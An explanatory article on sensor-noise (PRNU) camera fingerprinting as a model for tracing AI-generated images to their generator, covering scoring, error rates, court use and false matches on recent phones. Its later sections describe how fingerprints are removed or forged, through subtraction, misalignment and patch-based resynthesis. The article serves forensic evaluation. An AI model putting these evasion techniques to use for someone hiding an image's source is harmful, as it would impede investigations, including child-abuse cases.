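# Sensor-noise fingerprinting of cameras as a precedent for tracing AI-generated images to their generator, and how deliberate removal defeats it

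## Linking an image to its source: the basic terms and the attacker

Source attribution is the branch of image forensics that tries to identify which camera or program produced a picture. For photographs, the classic evidence is sensor noise. Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave a faint fixed pattern in its pictures, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Forensic analysts have used this pattern to link photographs to individual cameras since Lukáš and colleagues described the effect in 2005 (Kirchner 2022, *Sensor Fingerprints*). In 2018 researchers tried the same procedure on AI image generators and found repeatable patterns there too. Attribution of generated images has since become very accurate in the laboratory, at least when nobody tampers with the images. More recently, researchers have started to test attribution against attackers who try to erase the pattern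 or plant a different one.

Sometimes it is enough to know that an image is AI-made, but investigators often need to know which generator made it. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies, alleging that their AI system Grok had generated and distributed child sexual abuse material and other nonconsensual sexualised images (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). An image from another company's generator would not be evidence against these defendants. The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked around its safeguards. It had already sued one such person in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). A pattern in the pixels can at best identify the generator, and identifying the person who used it takes other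 evidence, such as account records. Identifying the person is usually easier with a camera, because far fewer people share a camera than share a generator.

There are also commercial reasons to trace an image to its generator. A company might pass off a stronger model's images as its own model's output, or a seller might present generated images as original work (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*). The same paper adds that developers want to keep generated images out of the training data for later models in the same family, because such images can make those models worse. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) argues for attribution on the grounds that, if a model produces something harmful, its developer can look for the cause only once someone has identified the model.

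The patterns in question are passive fingerprints: nobody put them there on purpose, and an analyst can look for them without the provider's help. A watermark is a signal that the provider deliberately embeds in the image, and signed metadata is a tamper-evident record that travels with the file and that anyone can strip off. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way for providers to meet their legal duty to mark generated content, and it combines signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, as the news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) explains. (The code also has an optional measure by the name of "fingerprinting", but that means a database in which providers register their outputs.)

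### From pixels to a score

Most of a picture is the scene, which doesn't help identify the source, so the analyst first removes it. A denoising filter $F$ produces a smoothed copy of the image $I$, and subtracting this copy from the image leaves the noise residual, $W = I - F(I)$. The residual contains random noise and whatever fixed pattern the source adds. It also contains some edges and texture from the scene, because no filter separates noise from content perfectly.

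A fingerprint is a statistical pattern that one source leaves in all or most of its images. It is hard to see in a single residual, but it stays the same from picture to picture while the random noise changes. Averaging the residuals of many images from one source therefore cancels most of the noise and leaves the pattern. Enrolment means building a reference this way from images whose origin the analyst knows. For a camera, a handful of evenly lit pictures is typically enough, according to Kirchner. The camera average gives brighter pixels more weight because PRNU grows with brightness.

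This invented example uses images of six pixels each. The first three rows are residuals from the enrolment images, and the fourth is their plain average. Image A comes from the same source as the enrolment images, and image B comes from a different one.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment residual 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
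| Enrolment residual 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Enrolment residual 3 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Fingerprint (average) | +2 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Image A, pixel values | 103 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 103 | 103 |
| Image A, denoised | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Image A, residual | +3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Image B, residual | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

To compare a residual $W$ with a fingerprint $K$, the analyst computes their normalised correlation:

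$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (W_i-\bar W)(K_i-\bar K)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (W_i-\bar W)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (K_i-\bar K)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages over the pixels, and in this example every average is zero. The numerator is large when the two patterns go up and down at the same pixels. The denominator removes the effect of the patterns' overall strength and keeps the score between −1 and 1. For image A, the products are 6, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 12. Dividing by $\sqrt{16}\times\sqrt{14}$ gives a score of 0.80. For image B, the sum is 3 and the score is 0.23.

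A correlation of 0.80 is not especially high for only six pixels. The correlation between two unrelated noise patterns of $N$ independent pixels varies around zero with a spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.4 here. In a twelve-megapixel photograph the spread is about 0.0003, so a correlation of just 0.01 would be more than thirty times the spread. A pattern far too weak to see can therefore still identify a source.

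The calculation assumes that unrelated sources have unrelated noise. However, cameras with the same sensor layout or compression scheme share some patterns (non-unique artefacts), which analysts filter out of the fingerprint to avoid false matches between different cameras. Many of the newer methods for tracing images to generators replace the averaging and correlation with a trained neural network, but they still need enrolment images and produce some kind of score.

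### Three tasks

How good an attribution method looks depends a great deal on which answers it may give.

In closed-set attribution, the analyst has a fixed list of sources, assumes the true source is on it, and picks the best match. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reports 98.9% accuracy on 25 generators, where guessing would give 4%. That figure applies only to images that come from one of the 25. If image B above scored 0.23 against one enrolled source and lower against all the others, a closed-set method would assign it to that source, however poor the match.

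In open-set attribution, the true source may be missing from the list of candidates, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer. An investigator with a stray image from the internet normally needs this option because, as Livne and colleagues point out, model-sharing platforms host hundreds of thousands of distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and new ones appear daily. Some methods are open-set only in part. *DNA*, a two-stage method from 2026, first assigns an image to a family of related models or rejects it as unknown, and then picks a member of that family from a fixed list. It therefore cannot recognize a new variant of a known family as unknown, and will attribute the variant's images to one of the models on the list.

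Claimed-source verification tests whether an image came from one named source. In January 2026, users of a dark web forum boasted of having made illegal images of children with Grok. The head of the hotline at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, said that the imagery "appears to have been created using the tool", in the foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). Verification would be the way to test the users' claim. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, describe another use, in which a provider has one checkpoint audited and then serves a cheaper one under the same name, and an auditor tries to detect the swap from the images alone. They consider this harder than choosing a source from a list, because the auditor may have images from the audited checkpoint and nothing to compare them with.

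### Two kinds of error

Verification and open-set attribution both need a threshold, a score above which the analyst accepts the match. A missed detection is an image from the source that scores too low to be accepted. A false alarm is an image from elsewhere that is accepted, and the false alarm rate is the share of images from other sources that are accepted. In the six-pixel example, a threshold of 0.5 classifies both images correctly. At 0.2 image B becomes a false alarm, and at 0.9 image A becomes a missed detection. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better fingerprint or a better scoring method.

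The best-known operating point in camera work comes from a 2009 experiment by Goljan and colleagues on more than a million images from several thousand cameras. They used peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), a refined form of the correlation score. Kirchner reports that at a PCE threshold of 60, they attributed 97.62% of images to the right camera, with 2.4 false alarms per 100,000 comparisons. That rate is more or less negligible when comparing one photograph with one suspect's camera, but running the same photograph against a database of 100,000 cameras would produce two or three wrong matches on average.

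Papers on generators often report the AUROC, a single number that summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the source scores higher than a randomly chosen image from elsewhere, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues tested their verification method on seven generators under 35 conditions, from untouched images to compressed, blurred and cropped ones. The average AUROC was 0.88 when they enrolled only images from the generator in question, and 0.97 when they also had reference images from its competitors. These are good scores, but the AUROC includes performance at thresholds so lenient that no court should accept them. A method with an AUROC of 0.97 could still miss most images from the source at a threshold strict enough to allow only one false alarm in 42,000.

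### The attacker

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker tries to cause them by altering the image before the analyst gets it. A removal attack succeeds if the altered image is no longer attributed to its true source, which the attacker might want to hide because it is a banned model. A forgery attack succeeds only if the image is attributed to a wrong source that the attacker has chosen, who might be trying to implicate an innocent provider. Camera analysts call this the fingerprint-copy attack. Forgery is harder than removal because, on a list of twelve generators, it requires one specific wrong answer, while any of the eleven wrong answers is enough for removal.

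Both are easy in the six-pixel example if the attacker has the fingerprint. If the denoised copy stays the same, subtracting the fingerprint from image A changes the residual to +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 and lowers the correlation from 0.80 to −0.22. Adding it to image B raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.80, the same as for the genuine image. Neither change moves any pixel by more than 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

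An attacker with white-box access can see the detector's inner workings. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the true source's score, adjust every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat. Real attackers may know much less. With black-box access the inner workings are hidden, and Yao and Juarez separate two cases. An attacker who knows which generators are on the list can collect images from each, train a substitute detector and attack that, hoping the same alteration also works against the real one. An attacker who does not know the list can still try compressing, blurring or resizing the image, though this only works for removal.

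Livne and colleagues use "black-box" differently, to mean that the analyst has no access to the generator's internals. An attacker who can repeatedly submit altered images to the real detector and see its verdicts has an advantage that neither level of access covers. Yao and Juarez exclude such queries from their tests of SPRINT, a detector that depends on a secret key.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of correctly attributed images on which it achieves its goal. They exclude images the detector already got wrong, since the attacker has nothing to gain from them. The share of all images that remain traceable therefore also depends on the detector's accuracy. If a detector is right about 80% of images and removal works on half of those, 40% of all images remain traceable.

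The change to the image must also be limited, because anyone can defeat attribution by painting the picture black. Formally, the distance $d(x, x')$ between the original $x$ and the altered image $x'$ must not exceed some budget $\varepsilon$. The simplest budget limits how much any one pixel value may change. Yao and Juarez set this limit at 0.025 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 6 of the 255 steps. Two further measures describe the picture as a whole. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures the average change in decibels, and higher means closer to the original; 35 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5 steps. LPIPS compares how a trained neural network represents the two images, as a stand-in for human perception, and 0 means no difference. The altered images in their tests stayed above 35 dB and below 0.05 on LPIPS, which they regard as satisfactory visual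 quality. Having both numbers helps because PSNR does not depend on where in the picture a change falls, although grain that is invisible in a lawn can be obvious in a clear sky.

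## Identifying a camera from its sensor noise

A camera sensor is a grid of millions of light detectors, one per pixel, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Light that falls on a detector frees electrons in the silicon, and the camera measures the charge and converts it to a number. Under perfectly even light, all the detectors should give the same number. In practice some are slightly larger than others and the silicon is not quite uniform, so certain pixels always read a little too bright and others a little too dark. These fixed differences are the PRNU. In slightly simplified form, Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, models what the sensor records as

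$$Y = I + IK + \Theta$$

$Y$ is the recorded picture, $I$ now stands for the light from the scene alone, and $\Theta$ is all other noise. $K$ has one value per pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. A pixel with $K = 0.005$ reads half a percent too bright, so it records 201 instead of 200, and 50.25 instead of 50. $K$ has no effect in a completely black picture.

The pattern is very weak. For an evenly lit mid-grey picture, Fridrich gives a typical mean square of 0.5 for the term $IK$, so a typical pixel is off by about 0.7 of a brightness step, or roughly half a percent of its brightness. Sensors have other fixed defects. Heat frees some electrons even in the dark, and in 1999 a Japanese researcher, Kurosawa, identified video cameras by the few "hot" pixels where this effect is strong. His method only worked if the clip contained some dark frames, whereas PRNU is present in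 ordinary pictures.

Fridrich lists five properties that make $K$ suitable as a fingerprint:

- Dimensionality: $K$ has as many values as the sensor has pixels, and they look random, so two sensors are extremely unlikely to have similar patterns even if they sit in cameras of the same model.
- Universality: all imaging sensors have PRNU.
- Generality: the pattern is in every picture that is not completely dark, whatever the lens, the settings or the scene.
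- Stability: it stays the same over time and across a wide range of temperature and humidity.
- Robustness: it survives lossy compression, filtering and many other common kinds of processing.

A test with a four-megapixel Canon G2 supports the last two. Fridrich took 720 pictures with this camera over four years, cropped them by up to half in each dimension, shrank them by a random factor of up to two and compressed them. The method still matched all but two to the camera, and both failures showed highly textured scenes. Uniqueness is much harder to test because it is a claim about every pair of cameras in the world.

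### Estimating the fingerprint

Under the model above, the noise residual $W = Y - F(Y)$ becomes

$$W = IK + \Xi$$

where $\Xi$ combines the random noise with the remnants of the scene. Dividing the residual of image $k$ by its brightness gives a rough estimate of $K$:

$$\frac{W_k}{I_k} = K + \frac{\Xi_k}{I_k}$$

The last term is the error. If $\Xi$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every image, the error has variance $\sigma^2/I_k^2$, so a bright picture gives a much better estimate than a dark one. The best way to combine independent estimates of unequal quality is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which here means by $I_k^2$. That gives

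$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_k I_k W_k}{\sum_k I_k^2}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable if the noise is Gaussian. The analyst doesn't know the true scene $I_k$ but can use the recorded picture or its denoised copy instead, because the PRNU is so weak.

For example, suppose a pixel's true $K$ is 0.005. In a bright picture, $I = 200$ and the residual is 1.6. In a dark one, $I = 50$ and the residual is −0.5. The two rough estimates are 0.008 and −0.010, and their plain average is −0.001, which has the wrong sign. The weighted formula gives (320 − 25)/42,500, or about 0.007. With only two pictures, that is still some way from 0.005, but the dark picture no longer makes the sign wrong.

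The variance of the combined estimate is $\sigma^2/\sum_k I_k^2$, so doubling the brightness of the pictures reduces it as much as using four times as many. Fridrich therefore recommends out-of-focus pictures of a bright, cloudy sky that are not overexposed. About 20 ordinary pictures, or half as many sky pictures, can be enough for a good estimate. The analyst doesn't need the camera itself if the pictures provably came from it.

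### Filtering out what cameras share

The formula for $\hat K$ captures PRNU along with anything else that appears at the same place in many pictures. Most sensors record one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels in a repeating scheme. JPEG compression works on small square blocks and leaves traces at their borders. The circuits that read out the sensor can also add row and column patterns. Cameras of the same model or sensor design share these non-unique artefacts.

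The standard clean-up has two steps. First, the analyst splits the fingerprint into four interleaved grids, one for each position in the repeating two-by-two tile of colour filters. In each grid, the analyst subtracts each row's average from that row, then does the same for the columns. This removes patterns that run along whole rows or columns. Second, the analyst converts the fingerprint into its component frequencies. A repeating pattern shows up as spikes at a few frequencies, while random PRNU is spread over all of them, so a filter that flattens the spikes removes mostly the shared part. Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint*, the page describing the code from Fridrich's group, warns that skipping this step lowers the match scores significantly and raises the error rates.

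Analysts can also use the row and column patterns to assign a fingerprint to a camera brand or model. One set of pictures therefore contains evidence of both the individual camera and its brand or model, and the method depends on separating the two.

### The match score

To test a picture, the analyst multiplies the fingerprint by the picture's brightness, because the pattern should be stronger in bright areas, and correlates the result with the picture's residual. How high must the correlation be? The answer depends on the size of the picture and on how noisy it is. Peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) solves this by comparing the correlation at the correct alignment with the correlations that appear when one pattern is shifted against the other:

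$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho(\text{peak})^2}{\text{average of } \rho(s)^2 \text{ over all other shifts } s}$$

The analyst leaves out a small area around the peak when calculating the average. The shifted comparisons cannot be real matches, so they measure how much correlation arises by chance for this particular picture and fingerprint. A PCE of 60 means the aligned correlation is $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7, times as strong as a typical misaligned one. In a twelve-megapixel picture, this requires a correlation of only about 0.002. A leftover periodic pattern also correlates at many wrong shifts, which increases the denominator and gives some protection against false matches. Analysts can also use the same PCE threshold for different cameras, which they could not do with plain correlation.

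Matching a picture to a fingerprint requires their pixels to line up. If someone has cropped or shrunk the picture, the analyst has to search through possible positions and sizes, and each extra attempt adds a chance of a false match. As Kirchner explains, cameras can also cause misalignment when they correct lens distortion or merge several exposures into one picture. Misalignment usually causes a missed detection.

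### A million pictures from Flickr

By 2009 the method had worked in small experiments, but courts and police needed error rates. In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) avoided having to acquire thousands of cameras by using pictures people had posted on Flickr. Fridrich gives the total as 1,024,050 images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a PCE threshold of 60, the test missed 2.4% of true matches and produced 2.4 false alarms per 100,000 comparisons. These results made 60 the usual threshold.

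Goljan and colleagues also tested images against a database of fingerprints, as an investigator would with a picture of unknown origin. For one picture and all 6,896 cameras, the expected number of false matches is 6,896 × 0.000024, or about 0.17. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 15%. With a database of a million cameras, the expected number rises to about 24. If the search also finds the right camera, it will be one of about 25 matches, so a match at that scale gives investigators a camera to check but doesn't establish that it took the picture.

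In theory, false matches should be far rarer than this. If the correlations at wrong alignments follow a Gaussian distribution, a single comparison with the wrong camera has about a 5 in $10^{15}$ chance of reaching a PCE of 60, which requires a value more than 7.7 standard deviations above the mean. The measured rate is some five billion times higher. Searching over alignments can't account for the difference, because even trying all twelve million positions in a twelve-megapixel picture would only raise the theoretical rate to about 6 in 100 million.

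Goljan and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, meaning the method is at least this good. That would make sense if some of the supposed errors came from the data. For example, a camera shared by two Flickr users would produce "false" matches that are actually correct. The other likely cause is the Gaussian assumption, which fails when two cameras share a pattern that the clean-up missed. Binghamton University's code page describes hidden periodic patterns as "a latent source of false identification". If wrong labels cause most of the errors, the true false alarm rate is lower than 2.4 in 100,000, but if shared patterns do, there is no single rate, and some pairs of cameras produce false matches much more often than average.

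### Why the analyst needs no list of cameras

The analyst uses PCE to test whether the residual contains one particular camera's fingerprint, and the calculation doesn't involve any other camera. The method is therefore inherently open-set, since a picture can fail the test against every enrolled camera.

To set the threshold, the analyst needs to know what scores non-matching pictures produce, and can measure this with pictures from any other cameras. Fridrich checked the Canon G2's fingerprint against 915 internet pictures from more than 100 other cameras, and the method rejected all of them. She did not need fingerprints for those other cameras. For the related task of finding altered regions in a photograph, she proposes estimating the whole distribution of non-matching scores by correlating the expected pattern with residuals from other cameras. If sensor patterns are independent, a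 sample of existing cameras can stand in for all those the analyst has never seen, including models that are not yet on sale.

Identifying a camera from its sensor noise depends on its noise pattern being independent of other cameras' patterns. If cameras of one model share a pattern, testing against a random collection of other cameras makes the method look far more reliable than it is, so the "no match" scores have to come from cameras of the same model. In *Identification of Cameras With Photo Response Non-Uniformity (PRNU) in Large Databases* (2010), Geradts and Van Houten of the Netherlands Forensic Institute call for a fresh validation in each case, with evenly lit pictures from at least ten cameras of the same make and model.

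### Use in court

Prosecutors have used the method as evidence in criminal cases. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) cites United States v. Nathan Allen Railey, a 2011 federal case in the Southern District of Alabama. The news outlet Innovation Trail reported that Fridrich's team served as an expert witness in the takedown of a major European child pornography ring. Forensic software for police, including a program from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, implements the method.

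Under the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, US federal courts consider a method's error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024) write in *Forensic Camera Identification* that the error rate for PRNU comes mainly from the Flickr test. They point out that people upload their best pictures to Flickr, so the test included very few badly exposed ones. The original data are also no longer available.

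Martin and colleagues therefore ran the standard algorithm on 8,400 pictures from 28 smartphones, some of them deliberately too dark or too bright. With normal exposure, the method found every true match and rejected 99.92% of the false ones. That is still 80 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, more than thirty times the Flickr rate of 2.4. For dark pictures the rejection rate fell to 99.46%, or roughly one false match in 200 comparisons. For overexposed pictures the main problem was missed matches, as the method found only 82.9% of the true ones. Martin and colleagues call their study preliminary, and 28 phones is a small sample. Still, an expert who quotes the Flickr rate for a dark phone picture could be understating the risk of a false match by a factor of 200.

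### False matches between cameras of one model

Iuliani and colleagues returned to Flickr to see whether the old error rates still held for newer devices. They collected more than 33,000 pictures from 372 smartphones and 114 cameras, covering 70 models in all. For each device they built a fingerprint from 20 to 35 pictures and compared it with pictures that other users had taken with the same model. This is a harder test than comparing it with random cameras, and for many models the result was fine. Twelve of the thirteen iPhone models had false alarm rates below 1% at the threshold of 60. Others did very badly:

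| Model and resolution | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Samsung Galaxy S9, 12 megapixels | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Apple iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

The Fujifilm matches were not cases of one person with two Flickr accounts, because the camera writes its serial number into each file and the serial numbers differed. For the iPhone 11 Pro and a Samsung model, the evidence against this explanation was location tags, which showed that the matching pictures came from places far apart. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, since pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for the right one.

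Iuliani and colleagues could not find one cause for all of this. Fontani's employer, the forensic software company Amped, had meanwhile published early results on its blog. In *Is PRNU Camera Identification Still Reliable?*, the company advised examiners to test other devices of the same model in each case, with the same firmware if possible. The Dutch institute had given similar advice a decade earlier.

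Later researchers traced several of the false matches to software, including software outside the camera. Butora and Bas showed that many false matches between single-lens reflex cameras came from a pattern that Adobe's software adds when it converts raw sensor data into a finished picture (recounted in Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025, *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*).

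On the iPhone 11 Pro, the false matches came from portrait mode, which blurs the background. Blurring also removes the natural noise, and the smooth background would look odd next to a grainy face, so the phone adds artificial noise to the blurred area. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, found that this noise comes from a base pattern that is fixed for a given iPhone model and operating system version. The phone adjusts the strength of the noise to the brightness of the scene, much as PRNU varies with brightness, so the noise ends up in the estimated fingerprint. One of the three Flickr users whose iPhones matched each other had posted only portraits, and all of that user's false matches were in portrait mode. When Vázquez-Padín and colleagues masked the blurred areas before comparing images, false matches fell significantly.

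Samsung's pattern also appears in ordinary pictures, so masking the background does not help. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues built a fingerprint from 20 evenly lit pictures taken with their own Galaxy S10, and compared it with pictures from other Galaxy S phones. Most pictures from the international versions of the S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ scored above 60, whichever phone had taken them. The exceptions were pictures that the phone had merged from several exposures. All the high-scoring pictures shared a repeating diagonal pattern of unknown origin. The S10's main and telephoto cameras both produced this pattern, although they have different sensors and therefore different PRNU. US versions of these phones, which have a different chip, did not match the pattern. In the cheaper A53 to A56 models, most scores were above 10,000 even when the fingerprint came from a different phone, which would be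 virtually impossible under the Gaussian model.

The S10's PRNU was still present beneath the diagonals. In professional mode, the phone can save raw sensor data from before the processing that adds them. When Vázquez-Padín and colleagues built the fingerprint from raw pictures, the false alarm rate on their test images fell to zero at a threshold of 60, and the method found 94% of the true matches. But an examiner needs the phone to take raw pictures, and the A53 to A56 cannot save them.

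### The newest phones

Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 latest-generation phones in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*: ten Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, ten Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and ten Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max. They used 20 pictures from each phone to build its fingerprint and 20 to test it. To keep the conditions simple, they chose pictures taken with the phone's most common settings and no digital zoom. They compared each test picture only with phones of the same model and software version, which are the hardest to tell apart.

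The usual threshold of 60 produced too many false alarms to be useful. Reducing the false alarm rate to 5% required raising the threshold to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone. At those levels, the method missed about half or more of the true matches, and on the iPhones it missed most of them. Portrait mode alone can no longer explain the problem, because the study focused on each phone's default processing.

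Loison and colleagues then tried a correction. If all phones of one model share a pattern, a picture from one of them will score high against all of their fingerprints, but it should score highest against its own. They therefore subtract from each phone's score the average score of the other phones in the group:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{PCE}(\text{candidate}) - \text{average PCE of the other candidates}$$

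| Phone and software | Phones in group | PCE threshold for 5% false alarms | True matches found with PCE | True matches found with corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending YLR | 5 | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending ZF5 | 3 | 1,802 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
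| Galaxy S25 Ultra, version ending ZBB | 2 | 719 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 213 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

The gains on the iPhones are large, which suggests that the shared pattern hides the individual one without destroying it. The gains on most of the other phones are smaller. All the figures are for a false alarm rate of 5%, about 2,000 times the Flickr rate. Loison and colleagues acknowledge that this is far too high for forensic work, but with as few as 40 wrong-phone comparisons in some groups, they could not reliably measure a much lower rate.

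The correction also changes the task, because a phone's score now depends on which other phones are in the group. Suppose a picture scores 1,600 against the phone that took it and 1,540, 1,520 and 1,500 against three others of the same model (these numbers are invented). A PCE threshold of 1,527 would accept the first two phones. The correction separates them clearly, giving the right phone 1,600 − 1,520 = 80 and the second phone 1,540 − 1,540 = 0. If the right phone is missing from the group, as happens when police have seized the wrong ones, the second phone's corrected score rises from 0 to 30, although neither the picture nor the phone has changed. Part of the good separation in the experiment therefore comes from always having the right phone in the group, which lowered the scores of the wrong ones.

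The corrected score works for a closed set of phones, so it loses the original method's great advantage, which was that it needed no such set. Loison and colleagues conclude that the correction is not yet suitable for real cases, which generally require testing one phone against a stable threshold. They suggest that a fixed reference group of phones known not to be the suspect's might make the score independent of the list of candidates. The examiner would still have to know the model and software version behind a picture to choose the right group, and the study leaves open how reliably anyone can establish these for a picture of unknown origin.

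## Removing and copying a camera's fingerprint

Image processing causes the false matches on recent phones by accident, but people can also tamper with the fingerprint on purpose. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen describe the fingerprint as "essentially a spread-spectrum watermark". Such a watermark is a weak, noise-like pattern that someone adds across a whole picture and later detects by correlation. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan had already compared their sensor-noise test to detecting such watermarks in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*.

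The fingerprint therefore has the weaknesses of a watermark. Anyone who can estimate the pattern can subtract it from one picture or add it to another, and watermark researchers had described the copying attack by 2000. A camera's owner can't switch to a new pattern after a leak, as a watermark's owner can, because the pattern comes from the sensor, which the owner can't change. Every published photograph also reveals a little more of the fingerprint.

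### Why denoising is not enough

People have different reasons for hiding which camera they used. Kirchner mentions journalists and whistle-blowers under threat, while *Beyond PRNU* (2021) mentions paedophiles and creators of fake news.

Although the fingerprint is a kind of noise, denoising the picture lowers the match score less than one might expect, because the score is a normalised correlation and does not depend on the residual's overall strength. In the six-pixel example, halving every value in image A's residual leaves its correlation with the fingerprint at 0.80. To lower the score, an attacker has to weaken the fingerprint relative to the rest of the noise, but a general denoising filter weakens both.

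A picture's PCE can also start far above the usual threshold of 60. One of Kirchner's examples starts at 5,617. Because PCE depends on the square of the correlation, the correlation has to drop by about 90% before that picture falls below the threshold.

Fridrich gives an example of a fingerprint that survived denoising. She took a picture from an Olympus camera, covered a girl with pieces of the house behind her, and looked for the forged area by testing small blocks for the camera's fingerprint. The test still found the forged area accurately after denoising and JPEG compression, which was possible only because the fingerprint was still detectable in the rest of the picture. It also worked after stronger compression, after a change in brightness, and after shrinking the picture to 60% of its size and enlarging it again. This was a single picture, but others had similar results. Rosenfeld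 and Sencar, in *A study of the robustness of PRNU-based camera identification*, examined what a "nontechnical, mildly evasive photographer" could achieve with ordinary software. Kirchner cites their study as evidence that the fingerprint is hard to suppress, as do Goljan and colleagues.

Subtracting a good estimate of the fingerprint works better because it leaves the other noise in place. Photographers hiding their own camera can easily get such an estimate, since they can take as many enrolment pictures as they like. However, Kirchner notes that correcting for the PRNU ideally requires the raw sensor data, before the camera's software has processed it. The subtraction must also be the right strength. In the six-pixel example, it was too strong and took the correlation past zero to −0.22, leaving a faint negative of the fingerprint in the picture. In a full-size picture, a clearly negative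 correlation would be as unlikely to arise by chance as a clearly positive one, so an analyst could treat it as a sign of tampering.

According to Kirchner, these methods work best when the attacker knows exactly which detector the analyst uses, including the images used to build the analyst's reference. Kirchner also describes a neural network from 2018 that removed the fingerprint very effectively when the detector used the same denoising filter the network was trained with. It did much worse against the standard filter.

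### Breaking the alignment

An attacker who has no estimate of the fingerprint can shift the pixels instead. The fingerprint stays in the image, but correlation detects it only if the image's residual lines up with it. Moving image A's residual one pixel to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, changes its correlation with the fingerprint from 0.80 to −0.53. With millions of pixels, the correlation would be close to zero.

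If someone has only shrunk and cropped the picture, the analyst can search for the right alignment. Fridrich's search enlarges the picture by a factor of 1, then 1.005, then 1.010 and so on, and at each size slides it across the fingerprint. It takes 201 steps to cover pictures shrunk to as little as half size. On a four-megapixel sensor, each step has at most about four million positions, which makes up to 800 million comparisons. The analyst can't save time by moving toward higher match scores, because the scores look like noise everywhere except in a narrow peak around the correct alignment.

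If each of $l$ independent comparisons has a probability $p$ of producing a false match, the probability of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^l$$

With the false-match probability $p$ that a Gaussian model gives for a PCE threshold of 60, a search of 800 million comparisons would have about a 4-in-a-million chance of producing a false match. Real false alarm rates are far higher. The search recovers true matches well, as Fridrich's Canon G2 test showed.

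It works because a few numbers describe the whole change. They can't if different parts of the picture have moved by different amounts, or if software has replaced them. Kirchner reviews three techniques that make such changes. Seam carving shrinks a picture by removing winding paths of pixels with little detail, a patch-based method rebuilds the picture from similar-looking pieces of itself, and inpainting fills in areas with new content. All three can reliably prevent identification from a single picture, but seam carving has to remove many paths and may damage important parts of the scene.

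In Kirchner's example, the patch-based method reduced the PCE of a 2,000 by 2,000 pixel picture from 5,617 to 32. The PSNR was 38.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3 brightness steps. The 32 is the highest score across all four million alignments, and pure noise would typically reach about 26, so hardly any of the match is left.

A trace too weak to detect in one picture can still be detectable across several. Kirchner reports that combining several anonymised pictures from one camera can partly restore the link to it. Suppose the remnant of the fingerprint in each picture averages two standard deviations above zero, far too little for a match. Combining pictures partly cancels the random noise, so with 20 pictures the remnant would be about $2\sqrt{20}$, or nine, standard deviations above zero. The analyst needs some other reason to think that the pictures belong together,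 for example that they all came from one account.

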